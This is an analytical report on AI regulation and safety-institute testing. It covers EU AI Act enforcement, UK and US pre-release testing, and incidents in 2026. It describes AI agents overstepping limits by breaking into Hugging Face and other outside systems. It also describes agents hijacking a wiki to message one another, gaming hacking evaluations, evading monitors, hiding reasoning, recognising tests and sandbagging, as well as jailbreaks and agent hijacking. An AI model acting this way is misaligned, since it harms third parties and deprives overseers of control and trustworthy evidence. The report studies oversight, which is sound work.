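Two of these delays came after the supposedly lenient Irish regulator intervened. Such delays can also be useful. Google, for example, added privacy controls before it launched Bard in the EU. But they hurt European users when the product is safe and the company is delaying only to pressure lawmakers.

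A company that threatens to leave a jurisdiction is trying to change the rules for everyone there. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still in draft. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Time magazine later published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category. Lawmakers gave those models separate, lighter duties. Other companies and some governments wanted the same thing, so it is hard to tell how much the threat contributed.

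In August 2024, OpenAI made a similar argument against California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of the current state law, warning that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that leaving would make no difference because the bill applied to any company doing business in California. He was right about the legal effect, but a state can still lose jobs and tax revenue if a company leaves out of irritation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, partly because it focused on the largest models.

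### Why market access limits shopping

A company can escape a rule tied to its location by moving, but it can escape a rule tied to a market only by giving up the customers there. The EU tied its AI copyright rule to the market. Countries differ on whether developers may train models on protected works without permission, so a developer could choose to train where the law is most permissive. The AI Act therefore requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. Its preamble says that no developer should gain an advantage from lower copyright standards elsewhere.

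A regulator has the most leverage over companies that need its market. The EU has about 450 million people, and few large developers would leave that market to avoid writing a safety report. A small developer with no staff, assets or sales in Europe has less to lose. If it publishes a model's weights, the files needed to run the model, Europeans can download them from abroad, and the European Commission may struggle to collect a fine.

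Market rules also do little to constrain models that a company uses only internally. A developer could run such a model in a country with no AI law and would need no recognition elsewhere, because the model would have no customers. California partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a developer left out a model running in a data centre abroad, the state would have to discover it on its own.

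## Do AI safety institutes build real capacity to oversee frontier AI?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can find serious faults in frontier AI, but only when a developer provides a model. Their testers have found weaknesses that the developers had missed, and the developers fixed many of them. The smaller institutes mostly do other work, such as testing models in languages that large developers neglect.

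When Rishi Sunak announced the British institute in 2023, some critics expected it to slow innovation or repeat tests that companies already ran, according to an August 2026 report in Eastern Eye, a British newspaper. Whether it repeats those tests depends on how much its testers can see.

### From access agreement to result

Return to the model that can break into hospital computer systems, and suppose its developer lets the British institute test it before release.

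Both sides agree that the institutes get access to frontier models. Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to submit models to the American and British testers, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already giving the British institute their main new models before release, as Narayan told Parliament in July 2026. Access is still voluntary, so a developer can hold back a particular model.

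The developer chooses which version of a model to give testers. The version customers will use refuses many requests, so testing it would reveal little about the model's underlying abilities. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has set up not to refuse. They also need the version with safeguards, to see whether an attacker could get round them. When British testers examined OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, they had helpful-only versions and could read the reasoning of the AI model that OpenAI uses as a safety monitor, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Outside attackers have no such access, but testers with only a few weeks need it to find what thousands of attackers might find in a year.

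Generous access also increases the risk of theft. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) held workshops to match each kind of access with its risks and ways to reduce them.

Outside evaluators have had anywhere from no access before a model's release to more than 20 working days. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some evaluators said they were getting far less time than before, while computing costs soared. With enough computers, testers can run a thousand automated hacking attempts overnight, but they can't speed up the work of learning how a new model behaves and what brings out its best performance.

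Short tests, or tests that allow little computing power, tend to make a model look weaker than it is. Evaluators usually cap the computing power an agent may use on each task. Staff at the AI Security Institute found that raising the cap changed how difficult a task the agents could solve and how fast the field appeared to be progressing.

In the hospital example, the testers would measure what the model can do with its safeguards off and how long a skilled attacker needs to defeat them, and check whether the model takes harmful actions that nobody requested. A common measure of safeguards is how long experts need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's rules. That time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*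 (December 2025). The institute's testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined.

Finally, the testers report their results. The developer needs the details to fix the faults, and ministers need to know the risks, but the public sees only some of the results. The AI Security Institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive. Withholding a working jailbreak is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished test was reassuring or alarming.

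There is no pass mark. The developer of the hospital-hacking model could fix the fault, dispute the finding or release the model anyway.

### What the British testers found in 2026

The British institute, AISI, tested more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI staff have built some tests that are hard to find elsewhere, including a simulated company network that an AI agent must take over. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second.

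The simulated network had no staff defending it, so the result doesn't show that either model could take over a well-protected company. But it does show an advance, because earlier models had failed partway through the same simulation. A minister could use the result to decide how urgently hospitals should repair their systems.

#### How far open models trail

The institute also measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. Its staff gave both kinds the same hacking tests, matched each new open model with closed models that had performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates.

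Two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months, according to the AI Security Institute.

If a closed model becomes able to break into hospital systems, its developer can block dangerous requests and suspend suspicious accounts. Nobody can do that for a downloaded model. The gap between closed models and downloadable ones is therefore roughly the time hospitals have to prepare, although it covers only hacking and may be different for biology.

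The institute needs no permission to test an open model once it has been published, but by then its findings can't prevent the release, so some protection has to be added during training. In October its staff tested removing dangerous biological data before training an open protein model. The filtering worked and did little damage to the model's other abilities, but further training might undo its effect.

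#### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers increasingly use AI agents for long tasks and monitor them as they work, often with a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how such oversight might fail as models improve. AISI staff then tracked the warning signs when they tested new models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

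Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. They are also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to. In weakly protected simulations, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

The result is less alarming than it sounds. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the testers used a version of one leading model with its safeguards off, and the success rate excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which were most of them. The monitor caught nearly all of the most complicated attempts. The institute gave no estimate of how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use.

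The finding is still good evidence of capacity. A developer can test its own models in depth, but it usually can't see its rivals' unreleased ones, so it would struggle to tell a general trend from a quirk of its own training. The trend also affects the institute, because its testers read a model's written reasoning to find out why it behaved as it did.

#### Can the scores be trusted?

In July, the institute reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Models sometimes take a shortcut the test's designers didn't intend, such as finding the answer instead of breaking into the system. A high score may then exaggerate a model's hacking skill, though looking for shortcuts is also useful in hacking.

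Testers can correct for this only by reading what the agent did, and a long task can produce thousands of pages. The institute has published a tool, Transect, that helps people follow an agent's work and find the parts that need a closer look. Judging a frontier model therefore takes trained people as well as automated tests, which is one reason a small institute can't do the same job just by downloading the software.

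### When a finding changed a product

Test results have changed products in at least three documented cases. Burges Salmon's summary describes two involving OpenAI, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes one involving Anthropic.

| Testers | Product | Finding | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | ChatGPT Agent | Two new weaknesses that could let an attacker control a session and impersonate the user | Fixed them within one business day |
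| UK institute | GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | More than a dozen weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse | Changed the product, the enforcement of its policies and the training of its filters |
| UK institute | Anthropic's Claude models | Ways round the safeguards | Changed its defences |

In the ChatGPT Agent case, the American testers combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions make an AI agent work for the attacker. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI had built the product with its own security staff, so the testers did more than repeat the company's work.

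All three cases involved weaknesses that a developer would want to fix because they could embarrass the company or harm its customers, and the fixes were fairly cheap. No public case appears to exist in which an institute's finding led a developer to cancel or seriously delay a planned release. The cases therefore show that institutes can make willing companies' products safer, but it is unclear what would happen if a finding threatened a company's main source of revenue.

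The developers had also given the testers real-time information about how their filters responded. The best practical argument for voluntary access is that, according to Burges Salmon, this information and the long working relationship helped the testers find more sophisticated weaknesses and the developers fix them faster.

### The American testers

US CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards. The newer agreements allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret information about hostile states' methods, which private evaluators could not easily do.

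American officials publish more about foreign models than about unreleased American ones. In September 2025, US CAISI reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The measurement can be correct, but the choice to publish it may have been selective, since the Commerce Department also promotes American business.

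A second country's institute can make test results more credible. In July 2026, British and American testers jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. Britain's involvement makes an American finding about a Chinese competitor more convincing, although Britain is a close US ally and not neutral.

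A second test is useful even when nobody has a motive to mislead, as earlier work by the American and British institutes shows. In 2024 both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In the American test, it solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, slightly below the best earlier model's 35%. In the British test, it solved 36% of a set of apprentice-level challenges, compared with 29% for the best earlier model.

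The difference in the American test was one challenge, with 13 solved instead of 14. A minister who saw only that result might conclude that hacking ability had stopped improving, and the British result alone might suggest the opposite. Each test was too small to settle the question alone, though neither was wrong.

### A joint test in ten languages

In 2025 the international network of institutes ran a joint exercise to test whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. Most developers test this poorly. Singapore's institute led the exercise, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK.

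The participants tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. An AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgements.

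Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, by an amount that varied with the language and type of harm. The AI judge was also less reliable in some languages than in others. A model could therefore give a harmful answer, and a developer that relied on an automatic judge could miss it because the judge accepted it. The participants recommended translations that account for local culture, because a literal translation can turn a realistic request into one that nobody would make.

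The detailed comparisons are less certain than the general pattern. If the prompts were spread evenly, each language had about 120 for each type of harm, so two languages could differ by up to about ten percentage points by chance.

The network's next exercise, in July 2025, examined the risk that AI agents would leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Participants focused more on how to run such tests than on which model did best. That was sensible at an early stage, but it gave regulators little they could use against a particular product.

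#### What the smaller institutes add

Kenya's participants can judge whether an answer in Kiswahili is dangerous or merely clumsy, while the British institute would have to hire someone to do that. Local knowledge also helps testers recognise insulting stereotypes, such as those about an Indian caste or an Indonesian ethnic group, that a tester in London or Washington might miss. In late 2024 the Singapore government organised a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four language models, and they found more of it in regional languages than in English.

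Small institutes add less when they repeat English-language tests of hacking or biology. Testing the same skills again has some value if they use different tests, as the two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show, but little if they reuse the British institute's software and questions. Each extra request for early access also takes up a developer's time.

Some governments have chosen to cooperate instead. The British and Australian institutes agreed in May 2026 to share research and work together on good testing practice, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI the next month. A small institute with a research-sharing agreement could use the larger one's results on hacking, but it would lose that information if the larger institute lost its access to AI models.

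### Access that a developer can withdraw

In June 2026, a British minister told the House of Lords that the UK's AI safety institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Another speaker in the same debate, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to anyone who wasn't a US citizen.

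In early September, Anthropic left the UK institute out of its pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. MPs questioned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the decision in the House of Commons. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that it also raised British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

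Weeks earlier, the institute had disclosed that the previous model, Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions during a test. The timing alone doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding another embarrassing report, though a sceptic might suspect it. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, because people could misuse its abilities in hacking and biology. This restriction would explain the decision equally well.

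By 25 September the White House had asked for a US review before the UK AI Security Institute's tests, and the institute lost its early access for 17 days as a result. The White House's explanation was "Because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

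The British testers could still have examined the models after release, but as eWeek points out, they would have missed the period before launch when a developer can change the safeguards. In the hospital example, the developer might fix the fault only after criminals had started to exploit it.

The institute had the same staff, software and money in September as in August, but decisions made in San Francisco and Washington had changed what it could do with them.

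### Models that recognise a test

Critics also doubt whether tests reveal how a model behaves in real use, because a model that works out it is being tested might behave better than it would with a customer. The concern is realistic. In April the British testers placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed test environment on their research platform. Despite their precautions, it identified the institute by name, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

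AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in nearly every run of one test, a pre-release version of a new Claude model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its behaviour.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but only 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 95% of runs, testers will measure a rate of about 1.5%, roughly a seventh of the true one. They could look only at the runs in which it suspected nothing, but they would need 20 times as many runs to get the same amount of evidence. They would also have to identify those runs, which becomes harder if the model doesn't write down its suspicions.

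These rates are invented, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave no differently. The suspicion matters most for tests of what a model chooses to do. Tests of ability are more reliable because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, though it could hide one by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

In 2025, the institute's staff tested ways to catch sandbagging, in which a model secretly underperforms. One team trained several models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to tell them apart from the honest ones using ten methods. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Looking only at the models' answers failed when a sandbagging model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Giving the models a little extra training with a correct example of the task worked better, because it led the sandbagging models to show their full ability.

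This is an encouraging reply to the critics. But further training, the institute's best tool for judging an uncooperative model, requires more cooperation from the model's developer, who must allow it. It also sometimes raised the scores of honest models, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been hiding something.

### Former colleagues and research partners

The AI Security Institute recruits from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led a governance team at OpenAI, according to the institute. The institute has also signed research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Critics worry that its staff will be reluctant to embarrass former colleagues or future employers, or to risk losing the access their work depends on.

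A regulator that hired no former insiders might be worse, since few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model. It would be independent but easy to fool. The American study of bank supervision, which found large differences between examiners, found no sign that they went easy on banks in the hope of a job. An AI tester may be under more pressure, because an AI company, unlike a bank, may be able to refuse to let its examiner in.

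Some of the institute's recent publications suggest that it is willing to criticise developers. On 28 September, three days after the news of the White House request, it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (code that other programs rely on) more often than the company's earlier models did. If the institute's main aim were to please OpenAI, it could have delayed the report. But outsiders see only the findings it publishes, so they can't know whether it has softened or withheld any.

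Similar worries have come up elsewhere in British AI policy. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about him, and in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) she called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest. ARIA doesn't test models, so the case isn't evidence against the institute's results, but it does show how small a group of people moves between senior jobs in government and at the developers.

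Parliament has also had trouble arranging to meet the institute. Another committee, investigating AI and the workforce, asked for a meeting in July. According to its letter, published by UK Parliament, the institute didn't respond until September, and then proposed a date when members would be away.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises developers for basing safety claims on their own tests or on assessors they picked. It proposes a central organisation to accredit and fund private evaluators. A government institute already has public funding, so developers can't threaten its budget, but they can still decide what it can examine.

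### The October debate

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request and that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer American stance on international AI safety work. Narayan confirmed the next day that testing would continue. He was "very confident" about future access but warned that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement would last (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

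In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in the political magazine *The House*, the journalist Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. It was designed to inform ministers, but people now wanted it to protect the public.

The government had resisted that change for some time. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether ministers would give the AI Security Institute binding functions, Baroness Lloyd said for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. In April 2026 Narayan described the institute's job as building evidence to inform decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By July he was telling MPs that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. The inspection clause that ministers tabled in October went further, but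 it gave the new discretion to the government, not the testers.

Leaving testing to the institute and enforcement to ministers may be the best available compromise, because it avoids the problem the EU AI Office has from doing both. The institute's staff could keep their informal working relationships with developers, and ministers could fall back on the law when a company refused to cooperate.

A legal duty would still have to specify what companies must submit for testing. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* asks whether it would cover only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. In the hospital example, a model that can only describe an attack is less dangerous than an agent that can carry it out, and a developer could add the tools a week after testing ended.

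British law also couldn't settle a dispute with Washington. If the duty had existed in September, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had a good reason to put a legal obligation above a White House request. A formal American order would have been harder to resist, and the companies might then have kept their new models out of Britain. That would have protected British customers from untested models but left the institute unable to test them. British hospitals would still have been exposed to attackers abroad who could use the models.

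### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors told the prime minister that, if nothing changed, AI models might improve "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) described how AI companies were using AI to build their next models and cited evidence that this was speeding up development. The directors were highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without any human involvement.

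The warning has two implications for the institute's work. Faster development makes each test useful for less time, because the next model arrives before testers have understood the last one. A company can also use a new model to build its successor months before it offers either to customers, so an institute that tests models shortly before release would start after much of the risky work was done.

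Burnham read from the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. The transcript, published by the MP Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records four principles that Burnham wanted other governments to discuss before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly while working inside the companies. Another would require developers to be open about what they know and to report incidents quickly.

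Byrne asked whether the companies would accept this, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's published review of the company. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him that the pace of development worried them and that governments needed to intervene.

Testers inside a company could see models that it never releases. They would need a right to report what they saw, or they could know more than today's testers but be able to tell the public less. Placing five testers in each of six companies would take 30 of the institute's roughly 100 technical staff.

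## How did these bodies perform in the incidents of 2026?

AI bodies learned late about most of the serious AI incidents of 2026, usually from a company, a victim or independent researchers. The EU AI Office has since used one of its binding powers, the formal request for information, but it had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, the US National Security Agency (NSA), a much older organisation, led the public response.

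### The breaches, May to September

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI's cases are the best documented, partly because other people exposed them.

- 12 May: RubyGems, a public library of software packages, froze new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, as The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) later reported. The public did not yet know that OpenAI's agents had been using the site.
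- Late May: An OpenAI team saw that models in a test were reaching the open internet. The company let the test continue, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.
- 27 June: An OpenAI monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided not to stop the test.
- 11 to 13 July: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not notice for days, and the FBI became involved, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026).
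- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement. It did not know whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models had done it.
- 30 July: Anthropic began to disclose cases in which its Claude models had entered real systems. It had described four by 9 September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.
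- August: Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).
- 5 September: OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers had discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.
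- 11 September: Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems case, four months after it happened. OpenAI confirmed it within a day, but said its agents had used the site only for harmless tasks.
- 18 September: Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

Hugging Face detected the intruder itself, and outside researchers found OpenAI's other two cases. The UK's AI Security Institute did catch similar behaviour when Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology companies, complained that almost all public knowledge of the Hugging Face breach came from the company responsible.

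Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). OpenAI also reported the breach to the EU AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It is unclear whether that report came before or after the blog post, so Benifei may have been describing what politicians knew rather than what the Office knew.

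OpenAI had warnings well before any official is known to have had one. Its June alert came two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. If the company had been required to report near misses, an overseer might have had those two weeks to ask questions. But the AI Office could not have forced OpenAI to stop the test, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

### Two rounds of questions from Brussels

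Reports differ on when the AI Office first used those powers, probably because it sent two rounds of questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the first round to 24 August. Soares confirms that the Commission had sent it before 21 September and links to a report that it went to more than 30 providers. The questions covered how providers protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

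The second round concerned the breaches. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents, summarised the Euronews story in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) and reported that the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

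Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The August letters covered the same topics, so she may have been describing that first round. But according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg's sources dated the requests about the breaches to October and described narrower questions, in which the Commission sought more detail and asked whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. If it still had to ask that in October, almost three months after OpenAI's announcement, the companies had told it very little.

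On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

| Step | Taken by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to more than 30 providers, August | EU AI Office | Binding power |
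| Questions about the breaches, October | EU AI Office | Binding power |
| Incident report on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Legal duty, though lawyers dispute its reach |
| Talks about developers' plans to control their models better | Commission and developers | Voluntary |
| Meeting of leading developers on the pace of AI, announced in September | Commission president | Invitation |
| Testing the models, ordering changes or imposing fines | Nobody, as far as the public knows | Binding powers, unused |

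Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI also reported the wiki case. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed that a report had arrived. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the case. Both versions might be explained if OpenAI filed its report only after journalists had the story. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Regnier would not say when the report arrived.

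### Does the law cover a model under test?

The EU's main legal problem was the AI Act's coverage, because the Act exempts research and testing before release. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the German think tank cep, points out that the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the breach mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

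However, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI was already selling it in Europe, as DIGITAL SME noted. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach but might not require reports of future incidents. A company whose escaped agents all ran on an unreleased model would have a good argument for not reporting the incident.

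The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. On that reading, a breach during internal research could show that the developer had assessed the risks badly, and Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to argue this. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no consensus on this because the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts a product on the market.

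The text supports both readings. Developers must tell the Commission about a very powerful model before they release it, so lawmakers clearly intended some duties to start early. But lawmakers also wrote the research exemption, and a fined developer would probably ask the EU's Court of Justice to decide which reading is correct.

The law also does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. According to The Next Web, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents on the wiki stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly applied. OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems either, and Euractiv infers that the company interprets "serious incident"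 narrowly.

American law had a similar gap. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so it probably did not apply to the Hugging Face breach. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

### Detection and results

A clearer reporting duty would work only if the developer noticed the problem, and according to The Next Web, none of the monitoring in place caught the wiki takeover. An overseer with enough capacity would need its own sources. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could matter more than it seems. Some OpenAI employees knew in late May that models were getting out, and if any of them had reported it, the AI Office would have known seven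 weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Finding out why the models behaved this way was harder still. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI concluded that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Outsiders can't easily discover this by testing a finished model, because the evidence is in the training records. The Commission can demand these records, but its 36 specialists would need the skill and time to interpret them.

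*Coherence* was better. Nobody in the EU disputed that the AI Office should lead, although the Commission sent mixed messages about what was necessary. In September a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, while in the same week Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to bring the leading developers together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Britain's arrangement was less settled, since the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were still working out their roles in AI incidents in October.

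The consequences for the companies are harder to trace to any AI body. When OpenAI confirmed the wiki case on 5 September, it promised an internal framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models more quickly, which it announced on 16 September. The researchers who exposed the case therefore probably influenced the company more than the AI Office's August letters did.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a power to restrict a model has limits because a developer can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators might instead require the company to limit its models' internet access until it has solved the safety problem. Such an order would address the test conditions, which matter more here than the particular model.

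### Is it too early to judge the AI Office?

All three of OpenAI's cases happened before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, which is a strong argument in the Office's defence. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach 12 days before those powers took effect. Benifei himself thinks the Office has the necessary powers but needs more money, expertise and political backing.

The Commission moved at a similar speed under the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest online platforms in late August 2023. It sent questions to X that October, opened formal proceedings in December and imposed its first fine two years later. On that schedule, a case against OpenAI opened this winter would lead to a fine around the end of 2028, long after the company had replaced the models involved.

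This defence is weaker on incident reporting. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, so the Office had a year to explain what counted as serious. It published a reporting template in November 2025, but companies and lawyers were still arguing about that threshold ten months later. OpenAI's silence on RubyGems also continued after 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. If the Commission can show that the incident was reportable, that silence would therefore be easier to punish than the breaches.

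The other defence is that some cooperation has to be confidential. Companies tell officials more if they trust them not to publish it, and a detailed account of a breach could help someone repeat it. The AI Office and the UK institute may therefore have known and done more than the public can see. But the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, which suggests that private cooperation had fallen short. The Commission could publish the date each incident report arrived without helping an attacker.

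### The cryptography findings

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had been testing unreleased models when, independently of the other, it discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Because the flaws are mathematical, the companies can't remove them by changing a model. Organisations that use the affected methods have to replace those methods.

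The companies say they reported their findings to the US government "promptly", and they consulted officials on what to disclose and when. Outsiders cannot check how prompt the reports were because the companies will not publish exact discovery dates, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out.

The public learned of the findings on 2 December from two official notices. In one, the NSA alone warned of "a significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat. The notices are consistent if the NSA's own warning was about secrets that must be kept for decades, since an enemy can record encrypted messages now and read them later. But neither notice made that distinction clear enough for Reuters to reconcile them immediately.

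*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before officials and the companies coordinated their message on 5 December. Johnson took the joint statement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026).

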